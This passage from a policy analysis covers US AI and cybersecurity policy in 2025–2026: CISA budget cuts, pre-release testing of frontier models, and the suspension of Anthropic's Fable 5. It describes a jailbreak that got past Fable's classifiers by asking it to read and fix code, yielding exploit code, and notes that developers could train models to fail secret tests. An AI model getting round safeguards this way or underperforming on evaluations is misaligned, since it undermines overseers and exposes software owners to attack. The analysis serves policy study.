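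The phrase would be most useful if it meant that agencies should not record opinions as vulnerabilities, but there is little sign that anyone intended that meaning. No agency is known to have planned to record opinions this way. A one-line definition in the order, where it would have bound agencies, could have prevented this, but the order has none. Without one, an official who takes the fact sheet seriously has to guess whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability or whether fixing it counts as censorship.

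The phrase was most likely a political signal. It appears in the same fact sheet as the inaccurate statements about elections and digital IDs, and all three take up familiar Republican grievances that the order's text barely touches. It also echoed Lutnick's complaint of the same week. The White House ended the fact sheet by crediting Trump with helping to keep the technology sector "free from ideological bias", a subject that Order 14306 also does not address.

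The known facts about the drafting fit this explanation. CyberScoop's *The overlooked changes that two Trump executive orders could bring to cybersecurity* (2025), published in August, cites sources who said it was unclear who had written the order. One said that agency staff had complained about how few departments got to review it. Another said that Alexei Bulazel, who ran cyber policy at the National Security Council, appeared to have had no role. The text also shows signs of haste. It renumbers the sections of Biden's order, then inserts a new "Sec. 7" that should have been section 6 under the new numbering. A fact sheet written quickly by someone other than the order's author, from a list of the administration's themes, would look much like this one. The writer may still have been sincere, since many people in the administration believed that federal AI policy had involved censorship.

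A wish to shrink the government's role is a plainer explanation for the deletions, and it would have led the administration to cut the pilot, the programme and the list of research priorities whatever it thought about chatbots. Jim Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told CyberScoop that Trump's team was "stripping stuff back" and wanted the government to do less. The Congressional Research Service similarly saw an effort to reduce the role of federal agencies.

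The signal reached some of its audience through Information Security Buzz, a trade site, which said that earlier directives had "emphasized regulating AI content" and that Trump had moved policy to technical vulnerabilities. The directive he was amending had no such emphasis, but a security manager who read only the trade press would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

### The 1 November deadlines

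The order kept two AI tasks, both due on 1 November 2025, and no agency seems to have announced finishing either. NIST's *Executive Order 14306* (2025), which lists the agency's duties under the order, includes opening datasets to researchers but reports no result. NIST last updated it in July. The law firm Covington reviewed federal cybersecurity developments from August to October and listed several NIST publications but no progress on either task.

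The date fell during the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November. Jean-Paul Bergeaux, a technology executive at the contractor GuidePoint Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that he expected officials to miss deadlines in Trump's AI orders because their staff were not at work. The shutdown is a good reason for a delay, but it does not explain the silence after it ended.

A lack of public information is weak evidence that the vulnerability management task failed, because the task consists of changes to internal procedures, and the intelligence agencies rarely describe theirs in public. The task also excludes some of the most important systems, because the AI section in both versions of the order does not apply to national security systems. Biden told the Defense Department to write matching requirements for those systems separately, and Trump kept that instruction.

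The dataset task is easier to judge from outside, although it requires little. Agencies had to make sure existing datasets were accessible "to the maximum extent feasible", allowing for business secrets and national security. An agency could meet that standard without releasing anything new. The National Science Foundation has since supported a collection of open datasets, including one on software supply chain security, according to ExecutiveGov. The foundation did not present the collection as a response to the order.

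A year after the deadline, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked experts about using AI in cyber defence. Several of them name insufficient data sharing as a key challenge in GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). They may have meant reports of attacks as well as research data, so this does not prove that the agencies failed. One option GAO offered policymakers was more research on how to adopt AI safely for cybersecurity, which overlaps with the priorities Trump had deleted.

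### How agencies handle AI flaws

The instruction that Biden wrote and Trump kept told agencies to handle AI flaws through the process they already used for other software, including tracking, responding to and reporting incidents. Agencies already did this for ordinary bugs in AI products. In May 2025, a month before Trump signed the order, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The flaw let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. Civilian agencies had to fix it by a set date, as they do with every entry on the list.

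Agencies must also share "indicators of compromise for AI systems". An indicator of compromise is a trace that an attacker leaves behind, such as the address of a malicious website or the digital fingerprint of a harmful file. Other organisations search their own networks for it. For a prompt injection, the indicator might be the text of the hidden instruction or the address of the page that carried it. Sharing this is no more controversial than sharing a sample of a computer virus.

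The evidence of a jailbreak is text that a user typed. If an agency circulated prompts that extract nerve agent recipes, developers could train their models to recognise them. But the agency would then be collecting what people ask chatbots, and if it defined misuse broadly, it might also collect political requests. Neither Biden nor Trump told agencies whether such prompts count as indicators of compromise. A definition would have given the White House's distinction between vulnerabilities and censorship some practical effect in these cases.

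The administration has since gone further than the order required. In June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to find AI-related vulnerabilities and distribute patches, as Venable's *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026) describes. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, arranged in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. These practices cover much the same subject as Biden's last research priority, methods for the "prevention, response, remediation, and recovery" of cyber incidents involving AI, which Trump deleted in June 2025.

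The advice is about what agents do. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's policies or safeguards, without an instruction from the operator or an attacker. If an agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email, that therefore counts as an ordinary vulnerability instead. An offensive or slanted answer from a chatbot is neither. The federal procedure for reporting such answers is the one Vought required in December 2025 for the language models that agencies use.

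## Effects on agency budgets, staff and cyber law

Trump removed no rule about speech in Order 14306, but in 2025 and 2026 he and his officials gave alleged censorship as a reason for cutting CISA, punishing its first director and closing offices that tracked foreign propaganda. A Republican senator used a similar complaint to block the long-term renewal of a cybersecurity law. In the same period the administration cut many agencies that nobody had accused of censorship, so the stated reason for a cut may not have been the real one.

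### CISA's budget

In a letter to Congress dated 2 May 2025 (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), Vought set out the president's budget requests for fiscal 2026, which began that October. He asked to cut CISA's budget of about $3 billion by $491 million, or nearly 17%, without itemising the cuts, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration proposes cutting $491M from CISA budget*. Security Boulevard's *Trump Proposes Cutting CISA Budget by $491 Million* (2025) quotes Vought describing the offices he wanted to close as "a hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex", the critics' name for an alleged alliance of agencies, researchers and platforms. The offices included CISA's international affairs staff, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although dealing with foreign governments has little to do with what Americans post.

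Congress cut CISA's budget by 9%, roughly half of what Trump had requested, according to Federal Budget IQ. The cut was part of the Department of Homeland Security's spending law, which Trump signed on 30 April 2026, seven months into the budget year and after a 76-day partial shutdown over immigration enforcement. In a January statement explaining an earlier version of the bill, appropriators had told CISA not to shrink so far that it "lacks sufficient staff" for its legal duties, CyberScoop reported. They also reaffirmed their support for its election security work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels* (2026). The Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee highlighted $20 million to fill critical CISA jobs and counter China.

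The next budget request came on 3 April 2026. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of Homeland Security* proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million and said the agency had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* pointed out that the request reused language from the year before and proposed ending programmes that CISA had already shut.

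Other budget documents give smaller figures, $361 million in one and $386 million in CISA's detailed request. CyberScoop suspected that officials had measured the cuts from different starting points because Congress had not yet passed the 2026 law. The Next Web's *Trump's FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* instead attributes the gap to transfers and new hiring, which reduce about $700 million in eliminations to a net cut of about $360 million. The smaller figures are probably closer to CISA's real loss. Cybersecurity Dive puts the agency's 2025 budget at $2.4 billion, and only a cut of around $360 million from that amount would leave the "slightly more than $2 billion" that CyberScoop found in the budget's appendix. Congress had not decided on the cut by the autumn, when it passed a stopgap law to fund agencies until 11 December.

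### CISA's staff and its election work

In April 2025 CISA was planning to remove some 1,300 people, about half its full-time staff and 40% of its contractors, according to a source quoted in *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025). The article linked the plan to White House anger over the agency's alleged part in suppressing conservative views. By August 2026 nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or lost their jobs, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

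The departures went well beyond people who had worked on speech. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Musk, fired CISA staff who worked on election security, incident response and continuous monitoring of networks. After a court ordered the government to reinstate some of them, the government put them on paid leave, The Next Web reported. During the government shutdown that October, the administration laid off almost everyone in the Stakeholder Engagement Division, which deals with infrastructure companies, universities and foreign governments. A federal judge ruled those layoffs invalid in December, and CISA rehired the staff. Trump's next budget request would abolish most of the division on the grounds that it is part of the supposed censorship hub.

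CISA's work on false information was small and had mostly ended before Trump returned to office. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, put its cost at $2 million in fiscal 2023, and CISA said it had stopped the work while Biden was president. In February 2025 its new leaders put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave and paused its election security work for a review. The 2027 budget request would close what remained of the election security programme, which had 14 people.

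In that request, officials proposed to eliminate 867 posts and leave 2,865. Cybersecurity Dive describes the main groups:

| Posts to go | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies left by layoffs and departures | 301 | None was "mission-critical" |
| Inspectors of chemical facilities | 223 | Their programme's legal authority had lapsed |
| Field advisers to local governments and utilities | 71 | The 2026 request had called some advisers redundant |
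| Bombing prevention and school safety | 63 | The states should do this work |
| Election security | 14 | CISA would focus on its core mission |

The election team accounts for about one in sixty of the posts. The inspectors checked security at sites that hold dangerous chemicals, and nobody has accused them of censorship. Since CISA had probably fallen below 2,500 employees by then, the request would still have left it room to hire.

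In October 2025 the federal government stopped subsidising the centre that states, cities and counties use to share information about cyber threats, and many members left because they could not afford its fees.

### The memorandum on Chris Krebs

In November 2020 Trump fired Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, after Krebs and other officials had publicly rejected claims that fraud decided that year's presidential election. On 9 April 2025 Trump signed a memorandum accusing Krebs of abusing government authority to censor speech about the election and covid. Trump revoked Krebs's security clearance and suspended those of his colleagues at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked, pending a review. He also told the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to investigate Krebs's conduct in office and review everything CISA had done in the previous six years for conflicts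 with Order 14149. Krebs left SentinelOne a week later to fight the accusations.

Part of Trump's complaint about Krebs has a basis, since CISA practised switchboarding while Krebs ran it. But Trump also faulted him for denying that the 2020 election was stolen. A federal official who tells the public that an election was secure does not suppress anyone's speech, and Order 14149 would not have forbidden such a statement.

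Taking clearances from SentinelOne employees is harder to defend. Those employees had no part in CISA's decisions, and other security firms could reasonably conclude that hiring a critic of the president was a risk. This comes close to the pressure through third parties that the Supreme Court considered in *Vullo*, although courts rarely second-guess presidents on clearances. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so the direct loss of security capacity was small.

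A year after Trump ordered the review of CISA, the Office of Management and Budget repeated its accusation in the 2027 budget request but cited no findings from the review.

### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency, which has added to the confusion. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share technical signs of an attack with the government or with one another. Without it, a bank's lawyers might worry that sending a rival the details of an intrusion would expose customers' data or look like collusion. Congress had set the law to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025.

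Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, blocked a simple renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. The committee cancelled a planned September vote on his own bill, which would have changed the law substantially (Axios, *Rand Paul's last-minute demands push key cybersecurity law to the brink*, 2025). Paul wanted new limits on federal contact with social media companies. He told Roll Call that his amendment would stop the government from "sending the FBI to Facebook and threatening them" (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency.

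Threats of that kind already violate the First Amendment under *Vullo*, but Paul has a reasonable argument for a statute, because few users could win a case after *Murthy* and the 2026 consent decree protects only a few people. A new law could give everyone else a remedy. However, the law he is blocking covers data about cyberattacks and does not affect whether the FBI may pressure Facebook. He is using it as leverage because other senators badly want it.

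The Trump administration shares Paul's view of what the agency did, yet it has asked Congress for a plain renewal. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that its senior cyber officials pressed for one. Congress has instead passed a series of short extensions:

- 30 September 2025: the law lapses.
- 12 November 2025: Congress revives it until 30 January 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) warns companies to prepare for another lapse.
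- 3 February 2026: after a gap of a few days, Trump signs a renewal to 30 September, which *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains is retroactive to the original expiry.
- September 2026: the House approves a stopgap that moves the date to 11 December, as Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported.

Companies did not stop sharing threat data altogether during the lapse, although lawmakers and executives had warned that they might. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange such data, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change". His members had already committed to sharing, though, so they were among the least likely to stop. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting, but nobody can count the arrangements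 that companies decided not to set up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) similarly found that it was hard for companies to make long-term plans.

The stalemate has also delayed changes that the law may need for AI. Daniel said that the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share, but he wanted Congress to add things like distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to renew the law for ten years, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Only the House's version of the bill includes the renewal.

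### NIST and the AI Safety Institute

In February 2025 journalists reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025) warned in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the firings might end the AI Safety Institute. The institute was barely a year old, and most of its staff were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already announced her departure.

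Axios reported at the time that it was unclear whether officials were singling out the institute for its work or firing the people who were easiest to fire. Many people assumed that its subject had made it a target, because Vance had just dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. But DOGE was firing probationary employees across the government, and the plan that threatened the institute also threatened more than half of the staff who ran subsidies for American chip factories, which had no connection to speech.

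The institute survived under its new name and kept its testing programme, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy it for censorship. NIST as a whole fared worse, and now adds context, such as how severe a flaw is, to only some of the vulnerabilities in its public database. Daniel blamed the change on shortages of staff and money. The database had already fallen behind in early 2024, under Biden, before the dispute over AI and speech. Trump proposed further cuts to NIST for fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk.

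### The foreign-influence units

Officials cited free speech most directly when they closed the offices that tracked covert propaganda from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. On 5 February 2025 Pam Bondi, the attorney general, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which the bureau set up in 2017, during Trump's first term. She said this would free resources for more urgent work and end the risk of further "weaponization", the administration's term for using government powers against political opponents.

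The State Department had a similar unit, the Global Engagement Center. Congress let its legal authority run out in December 2024, after Republicans complained that it had supported groups that gave conservative news outlets poor ratings. In April 2025 Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced it, which he accused of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center as part of a large cut to her office. She too said officials had used the center to justify suppressing speech.

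CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reported that the administration had cut thousands of federal workers with election security duties. Some of their units had passed information about accounts to platforms, so the critics' concern about censorship had some basis. But a government can stop sending such tips and still investigate the foreign agencies behind the accounts. The administration still thinks foreign propaganda matters, since it had CAISI look for it in Chinese AI models.

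### How much the censorship charge explains

The censorship charge was not the only cause of the cuts at CISA, because they also affected staff who did not deal with speech. DOGE fired incident responders, and chemical inspectors are the largest group of current staff whose posts the 2027 request would cut. Trump also asked for deep cuts almost everywhere. For fiscal 2026, the White House (2025) proposed cutting the non-defence spending that Congress sets each year by 23%, compared with 17% for CISA.

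Officials also made "weaponization" a standard reason for cuts. The Office of Management and Budget's *Ending Weaponization of the Federal Government* accused the IRS, the EPA and the ATF of it, among others. Few of these agencies had anything to do with social media.

If the censorship charge had made no difference, CISA should have shrunk about as much as comparable agencies. The federal civilian workforce fell by roughly a tenth in 2025, while CISA lost almost a third of its staff. Some of that gap may reflect the good private jobs open to security specialists, which gave them more reason than most officials to accept an offer to leave. The 2027 budget request follows the same pattern, with 3.3% less for the whole Department of Homeland Security but at least 15% less for CISA. The budget office's figures for all civilian cybersecurity, reproduced by longform.social, fall by only about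 $227 million, from $12.455 billion to $12.228 billion. CISA's proposed cut is larger than that, so cybersecurity spending at other civilian agencies was probably due to rise.

The National Security Agency is the closest comparison to CISA, because it also defends networks but has never had a reputation for policing posts. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the NSA escaped steep cuts, although the administration purged its leadership. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose budget Trump was increasing, so its better treatment doesn't isolate the effect of the censorship charge.

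The evidence suggests that the censorship charge was the main reason for the Krebs memorandum, the closure of the foreign-influence units and the end of CISA's election work. It probably also deepened CISA's general cuts. It explains little of what happened at NIST. The stalemate over the information-sharing law is the clearest case of harm from the framing alone, because Paul had no budget savings to gain and the administration wanted the law renewed.

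### Whether CISA's core work improved

The administration argues that CISA is better off without these distractions. CPO Magazine's *Trump Proposes $707 Million Cut to CISA's Operating Budget* quotes Kristi Noem, as homeland security secretary, saying that the agency had strayed from its job, which is to "hunt and harden systems". The argument is sensible in principle. An agency that half the country distrusts will have more trouble getting companies and local officials to share information, and answering subpoenas about Facebook leaves its leaders less time for hospitals and power plants.

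The money doesn't support it, however. Ending work that cost $2 million a year frees very little in a budget of more than $2 billion. The 2027 request would also take a good deal from hunting and hardening:

- It would remove $15.2 million from the part of CISA that hunts for intruders, trains agencies and manages vulnerabilities.
- It would cut penetration tests, in which CISA's staff try to break into an organisation's systems in order to find weaknesses, by about 60%, or up to 240 tests.
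- It would cut CyberSentry, which places intrusion sensors on the networks of infrastructure companies, by 75%.

CISA attributed the CyberSentry cut to better technology, and some of the savings may be real. Officials also asked for 53 more state coordinators, 137 posts they called critical and $66 million more for a programme that protects federal networks. These increases fit the promise to return to core work, but they are much smaller than the cuts.

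In 2025 and 2026 the agency continued to publish warnings and guidance, but Daniel said it was issuing fewer alerts and, as with NIST, blamed a lack of staff and money. Several senior officials left, as did David Stern, the main force behind a programme that warned organisations of impending ransomware attacks. In August 2026 Thompson and other Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the effect of the cuts. No one has measured whether the cuts have led to more successful attacks on American networks, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of attackers' access to AI and growing skill.

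By 2026 the administration was trying to replace some of the people it had lost. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, planned in March to hire more than 300 people, and that in September the agency was preparing to bring in about 250 to rebuild core teams. Even if all 250 arrive, they will replace only about a quarter of the people who left. Trump had meanwhile given the agency new duties concerning advanced AI models. In October it published a strategy that concentrates on threats to critical infrastructure and sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This is the narrower agency that Vought and Noem said they wanted.

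## Pre-release testing of frontier models in 2026

Trump gave CISA duties concerning advanced AI in 2026 because of a single product, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Officials had promised for a year to look for vulnerabilities and leave speech alone. Mythos was a fair test of that promise, since a model that can break into computers is dangerous regardless of what views its output expresses.

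### Claude Mythos and the May agreements

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws that the Mythos model found within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had a similar tool.

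By 2 June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The delay now came from checking the reports, telling the maintainers and getting patches installed, rather than from finding flaws.

This was vulnerability management on a very large scale, and Anthropic limited the danger mainly by choosing who could use the model. It could not vet the whole public, so it said that before any general release it would need safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which means output restrictions.

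On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, on terms revised to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This suits a narrow security remit because it measures only what a model can do.

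### The draft that Trump postponed

The White House planned to go further with an executive order and sent companies a draft on 19 May. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that developers would submit certain models for federal review at least 90 days before release, but other reports gave 90 days as the maximum. Participation was voluntary in both versions. Developers would also have given operators of critical infrastructure early access.

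Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he said "I didn't like certain aspects of it" and cited China. According to Semafor, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to stop, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had left his White House post in late March, telephoned Trump on 21 May. At least two of the companies the scheme would have covered, Anthropic and OpenAI, had favoured it.

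The objections that reached the press were about regulation in general. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomer" is a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. A year earlier, opponents of a federal testing scheme would probably have called it censorship, but this draft contained little that fit that description.

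### Order 14409

Trump signed a version with shorter time limits twelve days later, on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register has two main parts, a clearinghouse for software flaws and a scheme for reviewing models.

The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, working with the NSA and CISA. One of its jobs is to "deconflict" scanning, so that several organisations don't search the same software and send the same report to the same overworked maintainer. This was rarely a problem before models like Mythos. The order set a deadline of 2 July but provided no budget, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in the coming fiscal year. Trump also told CISA to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including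 the most capable models where appropriate.

A model goes through the review scheme in this order:

1. Agencies build a classified test of cyber ability and set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. None of them has a veto.
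4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press accounts often describe a review in the 30 days before public release. The order has no timetable for release to everyone else, so a developer could comply and still wait months before selling the model to the public, if officials preferred that.

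Trump's order lets the NSA, an intelligence agency, decide which models are covered. NIST is only consulted, and the order does not mention CAISI, which four weeks earlier had described itself as the industry's main point of contact in the government. The NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws, and it would get that model before most defenders. The order allows limits on how the government uses a model during the review but specifies none.

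On paper, the order separates security from speech more cleanly than anything else the administration has produced. It does not mention bias, ideology, misinformation or censorship, and it covers models based on their hacking ability, regardless of their politics. Biden's order, since revoked, required developers to report red-team results, and its definition of red-teaming included tests for both discriminatory answers and software flaws. Trump's scheme asks developers to hand over the model itself and not just a report on it, but they may refuse.

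A developer may refuse pre-release testing under the order, which does not authorise a compulsory licence. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created one, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. But the licensing clause does not limit the powers agencies hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5

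Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Fable 5, for the general public, was the same model with stronger safeguards, including classifiers to detect hacking requests. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to make Mythos-level hacking abilities generally available.

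At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, from either model, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company understood the reason to be a jailbreak. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

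Anthropic disputed the importance of this. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the errors, which defenders do every day. It later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all of those it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the Amazon report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had also given Moussouris the report. Anthropic's account is the only detailed one, because the Commerce Department has not published its own.

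Fable had all of Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The government could therefore reasonably treat a small gap in the safeguards as a warning. That would justify urgently demanding a repair, but it is harder to see why it justified withdrawing a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people used, particularly when the leaked ability was available elsewhere.

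Anthropic trained a new classifier, "working closely with the government", to catch the behavior in the Amazon report, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to a weaker model. It also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and, Anthropic wrote, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day, after 19 days without it.

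So a policy confined to software vulnerabilities had led within a month to a tighter limit on what a chatbot will write. This is good evidence for the specialists' view that such policies cannot be fully separated from limits on chatbot output. The new limit also hinders some vulnerability management, since a programmer who asks Fable to look for flaws in her own code is now more likely to get a weaker model's answer.

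It is less clear whether it was censorship in the strict sense. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were lawful. Some of the code that Fable now declines to write is presumably lawful speech, and a government order led to the change. But the change did not affect anyone's opinions, and the government could answer that it restricted an export and left the choice of safeguards to the company.

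Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon finding would presumably score near zero on the first criterion, as would a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to tell a rude joke about a senator, because neither would help anyone attack a system much more than existing tools do. An agency that used such a scale would have a technical reason to ignore jailbreaks that only release opinions. The scale still needs a list of harmful tasks, but the list would be about hacking.

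### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, announced on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

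| Model | Who limited access | Means | Who could use it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Its own decision | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | No general release |
| Fable 5, June | Commerce Department | Export controls | Nobody for 19 days | Back on sale with a stricter classifier |
| Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Export controls | Nobody for two weeks, then over 100 US companies and agencies | Partly restored on 26 June |
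| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI | Government request | A small group of partners | General release after about two weeks |

None of these actions formally used Order 14409. The classified test and the voluntary framework were not due until 1 August, and the Commerce Department acted on Anthropic under export law. The OpenAI launch followed the order's pattern, in that officials saw the model early and only trusted partners got it, but no rules yet set how long that could last. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best models. The test in *Vullo* gives heavy weight to an official's power over the recipient, so even a polite request in those circumstances could look much like a threat.

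Commentators with different politics reached the same conclusion about this. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Brennan Center (2026) thought the "chaotic" Fable ban might preview how the order would work. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which the government opposes regulation in principle but intervenes company by company.

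### The unpublished framework

In early August the White House announced that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, went to the White House to review it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives the fullest account of the meeting. Officials told the companies that they would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work jointly.

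The exemption leaves a gap because a downloaded model can't be recalled, and CAISI had warned that users can bypass the safeguards on models they run themselves. By that reasoning, an open-weight model with strong hacking capabilities needs a pre-release review more than Fable did.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria, and in September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked it to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. CBS News reported that month that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Adam Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*,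 an article for the legal site Lawfare. He asked which models it covers and whether a developer that takes part may still share a model with foreign governments. Conner had already made the licensing argument in the summer for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train a model to fail them, and attackers would learn which skills worry the NSA most. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that secrecy about the rules is harder to justify, though she accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. Export rules for encryption and computer chips have long had public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She wants the government to tell developers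 which abilities trigger a review, allow release by default when the time for review runs out, explain adverse decisions in writing and allow an appeal. She also wants it to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

These demands are procedural, but they bear on the dispute over speech. The published order limits the review to hacking. Outsiders cannot check whether officials kept to that limit when they wrote the framework, because they cannot read it.

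### CAISSI and the White House

Lutnick took "safety" out of the testing centre's name in 2025, and the September order on "Super Intelligence" took out "AI" too, although the abbreviation, CAISSI, still contains those letters.

The centre's standing in the government changed more than its name did. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the Associated Press's November report that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That story relies on two anonymous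 former officials, but it fits with the October one.

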